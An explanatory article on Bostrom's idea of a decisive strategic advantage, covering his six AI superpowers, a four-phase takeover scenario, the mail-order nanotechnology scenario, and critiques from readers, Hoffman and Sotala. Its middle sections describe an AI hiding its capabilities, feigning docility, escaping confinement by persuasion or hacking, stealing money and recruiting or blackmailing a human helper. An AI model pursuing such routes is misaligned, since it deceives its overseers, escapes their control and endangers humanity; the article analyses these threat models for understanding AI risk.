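# How cognitive abilities and starting resources could combine to give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage

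## What is a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The term is used in debates about the long-run risks of artificial intelligence, and its standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that a project has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". These could include money, information or followers as well as machines, provided that together they were enough. Bostrom thought that AI could create a lead of this size, and that the AI system itself might end up holding it. Writers on the subject use the word "takeover" for cases where an AI system or a group of systems gains control of the world against human wishes.

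### Superintelligence, takeoff and singleton

Bostrom's argument concerns superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it excels only at chess. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence would work and whether it would be conscious. Bostrom also warned against picturing a superintelligence as a scientific genius, and suggested that the gap between it and humans might be closer to the gap between an average person and a beetle. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, still calls superintelligence hypothetical. He writes that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, as many leaders of AI laboratories expect, but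 that other researchers are more sceptical.

The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is the takeoff. It begins when a system matches one adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, and it ends when the system far exceeds the combined intellectual capacity of humanity. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expressed the speed as a ratio:

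rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. Bostrom called the formula qualitative, since nobody has said how to measure any of the three quantities, but it shows how a fast takeoff could happen. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom named the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. Progress then accelerates unless further improvements become harder at the same pace. A rapid takeoff driven by AI improving AI is called an intelligence explosion.

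The speed of the takeoff affects how far ahead the leader gets. Bostrom estimated the gap between the leader and the nearest follower for six technologies that the Cold War superpowers competed to develop, including the fission bomb, the satellite launcher and the intercontinental missile. The gaps ranged from one month to sixty. With even the shortest of those leads, a project whose takeoff lasted a few days would finish before the next project started its own. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects could go through it at the same time.

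He gave an example for the cases in between. In it, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead of its rival. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is three months short of the crossover, and its system still depends mainly on its engineers.

The holder of such a lead might use it to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allowed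 for a moral code that enforced itself once enough people had adopted it, which shows that a singleton can arise without anyone first gaining a decisive advantage.

### An advantage over whom?

Whether a capability gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage depends on the state of the rest of the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be insufficient today. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state racing others to superintelligence would gain a decisive lead only if its military strength jumped very rapidly or nobody impeded it. If its strength rose gradually, rivals could start their own projects and keep up.

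A small group also faces the difficulty that the rest of the world does far more research. In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's (2014) reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team need not outproduce the whole economy, because it could aim to outmatch the world's armies, or it could steal. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm would be to steal from the world and go unpunished. His estimate applies more to a group that competes in the open than to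 one that catches everyone by surprise, and Christiano agreed that very fast and unexpected changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage.

Readers in the same group debated the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests as a smaller-scale case. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Sceptics pointed to the epidemics the Spaniards brought and the many local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI system would have human allies too, and might rise to power by advising one faction in a war between humans. If he is right, the system's own forces are a poor measure of its advantage.

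Only something that acts as a unit can hold a decisive strategic advantage, so great capability is not enough by itself. Grace observed that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no such advantage if different people controlled different copies and used them for different purposes.

Ruling the world is also harder than devastating it. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. Several states could devastate much of the world with nuclear weapons today, but none could rule it, because the others could strike back. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The researcher Kaj Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage"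 for enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, though not enough to rule it.

### Having an advantage and using it

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly draw on that period when they discuss superintelligence. Bostrom used it to distinguish having a decisive advantage from exploiting it. In theory, he argued, the United States could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or carried out a first strike against the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated a policy of this kind. Alternatively, the United States could have traded its monopoly for a strong international government, and it tried a version of this in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, an international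 agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he expected the other countries to outvote the Soviet Union. The monopoly ended in 1949 without having produced a singleton.

It is unclear whether the American lead was ever decisive. Bostrom wrote only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to achieve one. A commenter in Grace's reading group argued that a few atomic bombs would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Another doubted that the Americans could have kept control even if they had won it. The example is therefore more useful as a lesson about restraint than as proof that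 a single weapon can give one country control of the world.

Bostrom gave several reasons why human holders might hold back:

- People and states usually value each further gain less than the last. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.
- Many decision-makers do not try to maximize anything. They settle for what is good enough, or refuse certain acts whatever the result.
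- Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, and this uncertainty discourages drastic steps that nobody can reverse.
- Conspirators have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then turn on the remaining twenty-five.
- Conquest costs lives, money and moral standing.

Bostrom argued that none of these restraints need apply to an AI system. It might value resources without limit, take risks that a government would refuse, and see the consequences of its actions more clearly. A large enough technological lead would also make conquest easier. The point about conspirators stops applying only if the system is a single unified agent, since many copies with differing aims would face much the same problem as people do. The comparison also leaves out motive, because Bostrom treated why an AI system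 would want power separately from whether it could get it.

### States and AI systems as holders

A government or a company might control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or the system might act for itself, against both its developers and the rest of the world. Bostrom thought that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the system itself would be the more immediate source of power. Whether an AI takeover is possible depends on what the system could do without its developers' consent.

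Much of the writing from 2025 and 2026 uses "decisive strategic advantage" to discuss rivalry between states, especially the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to control it and use it to easily neutralize opponents and keep them subdued. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect about the same pace of progress but believe that humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. A third camp expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone such power.

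*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the first of these views entered American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but they add that if superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that escape is. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat a great power's armed forces must also accept that it would threaten the state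 that built it if it were out of control.

A state and an AI system seeking a decisive strategic advantage would face some of the same obstacles. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. An AI system seeking control would have to deal with the same submarines and missile launchers, and rivals who stole its design could build a competitor. But a state starts with an army, tax revenue, territory and legal authority, while an AI system may start with none of these.

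### Abilities and starting resources

An account of how an AI system could gain control has to distinguish the system's abilities from its starting resources. Finding a security flaw in a computer program is an ability. Starting resources include money the system can spend, computing power, permissions, running copies, human helpers and unmonitored time. Abilities can make up for some lack of resources, and resources for some lack of abilities. A system that earns money can rent computers, and a system with plenty of computers may be able to improve its own abilities. A system's indirect reach is the set of abilities it lacks now but could acquire by using those it has.

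Bostrom thought ability mattered more than starting resources. He listed six strategic skills, which he called superpowers when a system sufficiently excels at them, and thought a superintelligence could manage with very little else. He wrote that its power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one compliant human helper would probably be enough for its secret preparations. He was describing a system already far more intelligent than humans. For a weaker system, starting resources could determine whether it makes any progress.

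Internet access makes a good test of his view because it is a small starting resource with a very wide reach. A system that has it can read, write to strangers and use online services, even if it owns no money or hardware and has no one working for it. Whether a system that starts with little more than this could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on what one assumes about its abilities and the world's response.

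## Which abilities did Bostrom name, and how would each lead to control?

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a superintelligent system that existed only as software could take control of the world if it wanted to. He argued that people dominate the planet because their brains have slightly wider faculties than those of other animals, which lets them pass on culture and build up knowledge over generations. A system far more intelligent than people could build up knowledge and invent faster, and plan better, so it would probably be extremely powerful.

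Not everyone accepts that step from intelligence to power. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in Katja Grace's reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared without a similar gain in power. A commenter on the post asked why human success should be attributed to general intelligence, when better ways of storing and communicating information might explain it just as well. An AI system might have those too, but both objections show that power can't simply be inferred from intelligence. The argument also has to specify what the system would do with its intelligence, which Bostrom tried to do by listing six tasks.

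### Why tasks instead of a score

Bostrom considered describing a very intelligent system with a single score, such as an IQ or the Elo ratings that rank chess players, but rejected both. An IQ score is informative about people because researchers know how it relates to life outcomes. People who score 130, for example, are more likely than those who score 90 to excel at school and do well in demanding jobs. Nobody has such data for superhuman machines. If someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, Bostrom wrote, we would have no idea what it could do. It might even lack the general intelligence of an ordinary adult and consist of special-purpose programs that solve test puzzles extremely well.

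Broader measures have the same weakness. Shane Legg had proposed scoring a system by its expected performance across a vast range of environments, with each environment's weight depending on its complexity. Bostrom thought such work could help AI developers, but even a very high score would not show what the system could achieve in the world.

The word "intelligence" can also suggest the wrong kind of ability. In a draft of his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on AI risk, used the word for the ability that separates people from mice, rather than the small differences between people that IQ tests measure. He wrote that people hear the word and think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, overlooking that social skill and business sense also come from the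 brain. He added that the claim "intelligence is no match for a gun" overlooks that human intelligence produced guns, and that the same is true of money.

His argument applies to a species over thousands of years. Intelligence is little help to one unarmed person facing a gun, and a single AI system without money or weapons would have to use its intelligence to acquire both much faster than humanity did.

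Bostrom allowed that an early system might be brilliant at mathematics and programming but socially inept and weak in politics. However, a system good enough at improving itself could develop the missing skills, so its early abilities are a poor guide to its later ones.

### The six abilities

Bostrom chose the six tasks for their strategic importance, and each has a matching superpower.

| Ability | Skills it takes | What it yields |
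|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds, better ways for groups to form beliefs | A more intelligent system |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, working out how best to reach a distant goal | Success at long-term aims, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people and groups, rhetoric, persuasion | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states and organizations |
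| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems | Stolen computing power and money, escape from confinement, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, and planning the route to them | Military force, surveillance, automated colonization of space |
| Economic productivity | The skills for many kinds of paid intellectual work | Money, and through it influence, services and hardware |

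Intelligence amplification and strategizing do not by themselves give a system outside resources, but they help it use its other abilities better. The system can gain a missing skill through amplification and decide which skill to use, and when, through strategizing. Bostrom gave an example of planning that leads indirectly to greater intelligence, in which the system positions itself so that human programmers and computer scientists concentrate on improving it.

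The system could get what other people own or control by using social manipulation to recruit helpers, hacking to steal, or economic productivity to earn money. Social manipulation or hacking could also free a "boxed" AI, one that its developers have confined to an isolated computer for safety. Extremely effective persuasion might even be enough to win control. In his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom imagined a front-runner with propaganda so effective that other nations disarmed voluntarily, because most of their people had come to favour global unity.

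Wealth is a less certain route, since it depends on other people continuing to honour it. One reader in *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI share trader that gathered trillions of dollars or more. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets for good, and go back to signing for shares in person, before it let one trader dominate them. That reply is convincing if the system keeps its wealth in shares, but less so if it spends its earnings on computers and influence as it goes.

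Unlike the other five abilities, technology research could give the system things nobody else has, such as new weapons. Bostrom gave it the largest part in the final seizure of power. He added in an endnote that a superintelligence would excel at designing and modelling new structures, but that where good design cannot replace physical experiments, its lead over human researchers would depend partly on its access to laboratory equipment. In those cases, a starting resource directly limits the ability.

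### The standard for a superpower

Bostrom set a very high standard for having a superpower, but he stated it only near the end of the chapter. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, a system's skill must be high compared with that of the agents it is up against, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, its capabilities must substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* applies this second standard to all six abilities, which is stricter than Bostrom's text.

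According to another endnote, a specialized AI might earn its owners several billion dollars a year and be a great commercial success, yet its earnings would be only roughly one ten-thousandth the size of the rest of the world economy. To raise world output substantially, the system would have to be competent at many kinds of work. Similarly, an AI that made one laboratory far more productive would not have the technology research superpower if all the other laboratories together still achieved more.

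Bostrom inferred that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time. Where the combined standard applies, simple arithmetic proves him right. Let A and B be the capabilities of two systems, and let R be the capability of everyone else. Both systems could hold the superpower only if

A > B + R  and  B > A + R

Adding these together gives 0 > 2R, which is impossible, because the rest of the world cannot have less than no capability.

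The inference is weaker for strategizing, manipulation and hacking. Two systems could both be far more persuasive than any human they talk to, or both break into networks that human experts defend. Bostrom allowed for this case with an extended sense of "superpower", in which an AI has a superpower relative to human civilization but not relative to another AI. If there were several advanced systems, each might outclass people without being able to overcome the others.

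This threshold is so high that part of the argument is true almost by definition. A system that produces or invents more than everyone else combined already has much of what makes up a decisive strategic advantage. The dispute is over whether any system could get that far ahead, which in Bostrom's account depends largely on the speed of the takeoff.

### The four phases of a takeover

Bostrom described how the abilities might work together in a four-phase scenario about an AI system that seeks power and has no equals yet.

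In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a seed AI, Bostrom's term for a system that can improve its own intelligence. It has no superpower yet and relies on its developers' work and equipment. Outsiders could also intervene during this phase. Bostrom expected governments to nationalize a project on their territory if they thought it was close to takeoff, and thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a project abroad. But he could not rule out that intelligence agencies would miss the signs or that political leaders would ignore their warnings.

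The recursive self-improvement phase is the intelligence explosion that follows the crossover. The system uses intelligence amplification to improve itself and to develop the other five superpowers. By the end it is strongly superintelligent, though it may still have no money, no hardware of its own and no connection to the outside world.

Strategizing becomes important in the covert preparation phase, when the system makes a long-term plan. The plan may involve hiding how capable it has become and pretending to be docile. If its developers have isolated it, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. Once online, it can spread to other computers, which makes it even more intelligent, and it can earn or steal money to buy computing power and data. It can act in the physical world by hacking into robots and automated laboratories, by persuading people to help, or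 by paying for services. Meanwhile, it uses technology research to prepare its final move.

Bostrom thought an AI system would be better at secrecy than a human organization, because people inside an organization have interests of their own, and rivals can hire away an unhappy employee or bribe one to inform. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, which would make a secret long-term plan easier to carry out. This advantage shrinks once the system relies on human helpers, who can change their minds or talk to the police.

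The overt implementation phase starts when the system is strong enough to act openly. It might begin with a sudden strike that eliminates humanity, along with any automatic systems that could put up intelligent opposition. The system would use a weapon that it had developed through its technology research and put in place in advance. A system certain that nobody could stop it might not target people at all, but they would die anyway as it covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres. Bostrom also mentioned routes that need no new weapons and rely mainly on social manipulation and hacking, such as hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, or hacking into human-built weapons. He suspected that a superintelligence would find these routes needlessly slow, because they move at the speed of human minds and bodies.

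Bostrom added a rule that the system would not adopt a plan so stupid that even people today could foresee its failure. This excludes many science fiction stories in which the humans win. The system could still fail, because it might sensibly take a gamble with poor odds if neither it nor we could think of a better plan. The rule is reasonable for a superintelligence, but it guarantees only that the system would avoid obvious mistakes. Whether a good enough plan exists depends on human defences and on what is physically possible. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a critical discussion of the book, criticises Bostrom for never defining intelligence and for often combining different facets of it into worst cases. The four phases do combine all six abilities in one system, which is possible because the intelligence explosion supplies any that are missing.

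### The mail-order scenario

To illustrate how software could gain a foothold in the physical world, Bostrom retold a scenario from Yudkowsky's chapter. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The system solves a difficult scientific problem well enough to design microscopic components that will assemble themselves.
2. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories that make such materials to order and send them by courier.
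3. It finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or trick into receiving the packages and following simple instructions.
4. The components form a very primitive machine that can take further instructions from the system.
5. The system uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build with atomic precision.

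Bostrom assigned steps 1 and 5 to the technology research superpower, and step 4 follows from the design in step 1. He thought everything else took no more than human intelligence. Ordering from a laboratory is routine, and people persuade gullible strangers to follow instructions over the internet every day. The planning is also within human ability, since a human thought of the scenario. So only one of the six abilities has to be superhuman for the plan to work.

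The system in this scenario has internet access from the start. Bostrom noted that a system without it would have to talk or hack its way out of confinement, and if it was not good enough at either, it would first have to improve itself until it was.

He also considered trends that might make a takeover easier, such as cloud computing, networked sensors, drones, automated laboratories and electronic payments. A system could acquire assets like these at digital speed, although better cybersecurity might slow it down. But he doubted that any of these trends would matter, because he thought one pliable accomplice would probably be enough until the system could build its own machines.

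This claim about the accomplice depends on steps 1 and 5. One person is enough because the first crude machine quickly leads to much better ones. If it did not, the system would need more people or equipment, and more time, during which someone might notice what it was doing.

The scenario also leaves no room for trial and error. The designs work as soon as the helper follows the instructions, and Yudkowsky, who invented the scenario, imagined that the turnaround might take about a week. Bostrom's endnote about laboratory equipment suggests that the process would go less smoothly. A system that had to test and revise its designs would need repeated orders and a helper competent enough to report the results. Scott Aaronson raised a similar doubt about a scenario with self-replicating nanotechnology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post on a later book that Yudkowsky co-wrote.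 He felt that there must be practical bottlenecks that the scenario did not fully account for.

Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the details, which he considered unknowable. A superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human can, so a scenario can at best set a lower limit on how quickly and efficiently the system would succeed. But the scenario must be workable to set that limit, so the mail-order story would set none if step 1 or step 5 proved impossible or took decades of experiments. The case for a takeover would then rest on the general expectation that a much more intelligent system would find some other way.

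### Starting resources in Bostrom's account

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, summarizes the sixth chapter as the premise that a superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring all resources on Earth under its control. In the four phases, the system acquires most of the physical means late, by using the cognitive ones. It gets internet access by persuasion or hacking, computing power by spreading online or paying for it, money by earning or stealing it, and human helpers by persuasion, payment or deceit.

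Bostrom also gave a more abstract reason for expecting a small start to be enough. He defined a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient system that understood existential risks could use them to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. He thought the threshold was low, since present-day humanity has the necessary capabilities and lacks only unity and wisdom. A limited form of superintelligence would exceed it with only an ordinary screen, as long as a human accomplice acted on what the screen displayed. Above the threshold, the exact starting point hardly matters, because the system can work towards whatever it lacks.

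The condition about opposition is hard to meet, because a system that intends to take over the world has potential opponents from the beginning, and they could switch it off while it is still weak. Bostrom's answer is the covert phase, when people do not resist because they do not notice what the system is doing. A small start is therefore enough only if the system can stay hidden until it is too strong to stop.

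The system starts with some resources, so they are not among the things it has to obtain. In an endnote to his chapter on the takeoff, Bostrom observed that even a project working in complete isolation must have started with computers, scientific concepts and educated staff that came from the whole world economy and centuries of development. The seed AI benefits from all of these during the pre-criticality phase. It then becomes superintelligent inside the project that built it, before it has to find money, hardware or accomplices of its own. The order would be reversed for a weaker system that had to find its own computers before it could improve itself.

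## Does it take all six abilities, or would one or two do?

Bostrom did not think that a system would need all six abilities from the start. He wrote that it could use intelligence amplification to acquire the other five, or use strategizing and social manipulation to acquire the other four. If he was right, a system with one or two exceptional abilities could eventually become as powerful as a system with all six. How long that would take and whose cooperation it would need depend on which abilities it starts with.

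### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguished between a system's direct reach, which is what it can already do, and its indirect reach. He was comparing three forms of superintelligence: a mind much like a human one but far faster, many lesser minds working together, and a mind of higher quality than any human's. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post in Grace's reading group, each form is especially good at different tasks, but all three have the same indirect reach because each could ultimately lead to the others.

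By this reasoning, humanity also has the indirect reach of a superintelligence, if people can eventually build one. Bostrom accepted this, but added that any form of superintelligence could create the other forms much sooner than we could create any of them. That head start may decide a contest. For example, a country that could build nuclear weapons in twenty years has them within its indirect reach, but that doesn't help it against a neighbour that already has them.

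A system that excels at programming and AI research but cannot persuade anyone could still learn to. It could collect records of conversations, train a new component to predict how people respond to different arguments, try the component out on people and correct its mistakes. Persuasion is then within its indirect reach, which depends on resources as well as abilities: the system needs computers for the training, data to learn from and people to practise on. If its developers take away the computers, it can no longer learn to persuade, even though it knows as much about AI research as before.

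One participant in *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that a system that redesigns itself might have to relearn its skills after each redesign, so it would make sense to learn only what it needs to improve itself until its design was settled. Even then, it could not learn everything from books, because governments and armies keep sensitive information from those they do not trust, and projects that involve trial and error take time. The participant thought a rival project might take off in the meantime.

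Bostrom was unsure whether a system could have some of the superpowers for long without having the others. He suspected that building a machine with any one of them would be as hard as building human-level AI. But he could imagine exceptions, such as a huge population of human-like digital minds that was superhumanly productive without being superhuman at strategy.

### Turning one ability into another

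Another participant in the reading group suggested several substitutes for intelligence amplification. A system with superhuman skill at social manipulation could get human AI researchers to improve it. With a lot of money, ordinary human persuasiveness would probably be enough, and the system could get the money through hacking or economic productivity. A system that excelled at technology research could also earn money if it had some basic ability to operate in the economy. The participant thought that none of this required strategic skill above human level.

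These substitutions all involve converting one asset into another. In *Paths to singleton*, a 2016 framework for comparing arguments about AI takeoff, Benjamin Ross Hoffman agreed that an AI project can do this, but not necessarily at consistent or favourable rates. Money, for example, has no direct use to an AI system, so the system has to spend it on something else, which can cause complications and delays.

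Most conversions also depend on something outside the system:

| Conversion | Outside resource | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill into new abilities | Computers, data, a way to test the result | Nobody's, if the system controls the computers |
| Persuasion into research help | Skilled people and computers for them to use | The researchers', and usually their employers' |
| Research into products to sell | Laboratories or factories, unless the product is software | The manufacturers' and buyers' |
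| Paid work into money | An account that can receive payments | The customers' and payment companies' |
| Hacking into money or computing power | Poorly defended systems | Nobody's, but the owners must fail to notice or to undo the theft |
| Money into computing power | Computers for sale or rent | The seller's |

A system could obtain consent by deception, since a seller can accept an order without knowing who placed it. One reader in *Superintelligence 8* expected this to be easy, arguing that a chip factory does not ask what a design is for and that nobody in a supply chain would question a customer who paid generously in advance. Hoffman expected more trouble, because people would probably notice someone receiving a large amount of hardware, and the delivery would take time. Renting computing power would avoid some of these problems, but he estimated that it would cost ten times as much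 as owning the machines.

### Three possible starts

A system that begins with intelligence amplification alone depends least on other people. If its developers provide enough computing power and do not stop it, it can use its research skill to develop the other five abilities without leaving the laboratory or needing anyone else's agreement. But to have this superpower by Bostrom's standard, it must be better at intelligence amplification than the rest of civilization combined. A system that was only as good as one leading laboratory would not necessarily pull ahead, because other laboratories would be improving their own systems at the same time.

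A system that begins with strategizing and social manipulation needs a way to communicate, people who can improve it and computers for them to work on. It can use its skills to choose the right researchers and win them over, but they and whoever owns the computers must all go along with the plan. Simple arithmetic shows how much help it would need if it relied on recruitment alone. Let R be the whole world's capacity for improving AI, and suppose that the system contributes nothing itself. If it recruits people with a combined capacity of r, everyone else is left with R − r. The system and its helpers outdo the rest of the world only if

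r > R − r, which means r > R ÷ 2

A system that relied on persuasion would have to win over the people who control more than half of the world's AI research capacity. A much smaller group might be enough if it could bring the system to the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Success would then depend on how difficult the research needed to reach the crossover was, which persuasion cannot change.

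It is also unclear how far persuasion can go. One participant in the reading group said he could not quite imagine superhuman social manipulation. Another mentioned the stage performer Derren Brown, and a third replied that Brown does magic tricks. The first participant later suggested that a system this good at manipulating people might need something close to general intelligence, in which case it would not really be starting with one or two abilities.

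A system with only the technology research ability would need the longest series of conversions. If it designed a much better battery, it would need a laboratory to build and test prototypes, a manufacturer and customers. It could then use its earnings to hire AI researchers and rent computers, if the researchers and the computers' owner agreed. Bostrom doubted that a pure engineering system could manage even the early steps. To design things that work, it might need to understand what its users want, foresee how a design will behave in practice, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. The series would be shorter for a system that designed software, which it could sell without a factory, or a weapon that made money unnecessary.

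The number of steps matters because any of them can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has five steps that need someone's cooperation, and each has an 80 percent chance of success. The whole plan then succeeds about one time in three. The odds are better if the system can quietly try again after a refusal, and worse if its first suspicious request leads to an investigation.

Hoffman described some further routes to a singleton, though he was writing about AI projects, which include their human staff:

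- Prestige could attract the best researchers to the leading project without any unusual powers of persuasion. However, a project cannot become prestigious in total secrecy.
- Trade could make a project rich. But if it rents out its AI, wealthy rivals can use that AI to build their own.
- Fraud could bring in money before regulators have time to react. A very large theft might provoke a response that defeats the plan, while a smaller one might give no lasting lead, because other projects could do the same.
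- Conflict could favour a weaker AI over a stronger one. If the stronger AI has spent little on defence and cannot quickly change course, a weaker specialist in attack might take its resources.

The last of these strengthens the case that a narrow set of abilities could be enough, because it shows that a system can win without being the most capable overall. The others mostly show how hard it is for a project to use an advantage without revealing or sharing it.

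### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold is a more general measure of how little a system could start with. An agent above it could colonize much of the universe if it was patient and careful and nobody opposed it.

Bostrom described two thresholds, one for short-term viability and one for sustainability. A species below the first soon dies out, perhaps because it has too few members. Slightly above it, a species may die out or grow, depending on luck. Once a wise singleton passes the sustainability threshold, it will almost certainly keep gaining capabilities until it has an enormous number of them. Bostrom thought the gap between the two thresholds might be small.

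Bostrom thought the sustainability threshold was low because a singleton without opponents has no need to hurry. Natural disasters that could wipe out humanity are rare, so a united and prudent humanity could put off dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence, while it improved its education and decision-making. He suggested that our species may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, when it had stone axes, bone tools and fire, although he admitted that a singleton had no realistic chance of forming then. A reader in *Superintelligence 8* objected that people then had capabilities closer to those of chimpanzees than to those of modern humans with their technology. Another replied that Palaeolithic humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

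The low threshold supports Bostrom's claim that an agent can start with few abilities and acquire the rest, but only for an agent that nobody opposes. A large industrial country would probably exceed the threshold if it had the Earth to itself. Several such countries exist today, and they cannot all have a decisive strategic advantage over one another, so exceeding the threshold is not enough to give an agent that advantage.

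Opponents also make waiting risky. An agent alone in the world can spend a thousand years perfecting a technology, but rivals could use that time to catch up or attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition between states, argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. Hoffman added that other projects may join forces to suppress one that seems about to create a singleton, provided they detect it early enough. A system that exceeds the threshold could still lose to such a coalition or be switched off by an engineer.

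Bostrom recognized that power depends on what opponents can do, and he set his standards for the superpowers accordingly. Anyone who argues that a few abilities are enough must therefore explain how the system would defeat, avoid or outpace its opponents while it acquired the others.

### Crucial capabilities

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter, Kaj Sotala asked whether an AI system with a few abilities would have to become superintelligent to be dangerous. He discussed "crucial capabilities" that could make a system catastrophically dangerous at any stage between today's specialized programs and superintelligence.

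Sotala's blog post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have the abilities needed to take over the world. A system with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Since a system needs to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for the harm in question, Sotala rejected the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and so no system will be superior in all of them.

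Sotala concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He gave no fixed level at which these capabilities become dangerous, because the level depends on the defences against them. For instance, a system's skill at biological attack matters only relative to the world's ability to stop an outbreak.

He also lowered the standard for success from a decisive strategic advantage to a major one, which requires only the power to cause a catastrophe. He defined a catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. A system that destroyed itself along with most of civilization would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. Sotala's full chapter, which appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), adds that some defences might stop a system from taking over the world but not from causing a catastrophe.

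A system might not need superhuman ability to reach this lower standard. Sotala noted that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. The Soviet Union could once produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care.

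However, the first two examples involve enormous resources. A head of state can launch nuclear weapons because other people built them and will obey the order, and the Soviet programme had a superpower's facilities. These examples show that causing a catastrophe does not require superhuman intelligence, but not that a system with human-level intelligence and few resources could cause one. WannaCry is a better comparison for a system that starts with internet access, since it spread through computers its makers did not own, but it caused far less harm than Sotala's definition of a catastrophe requires.

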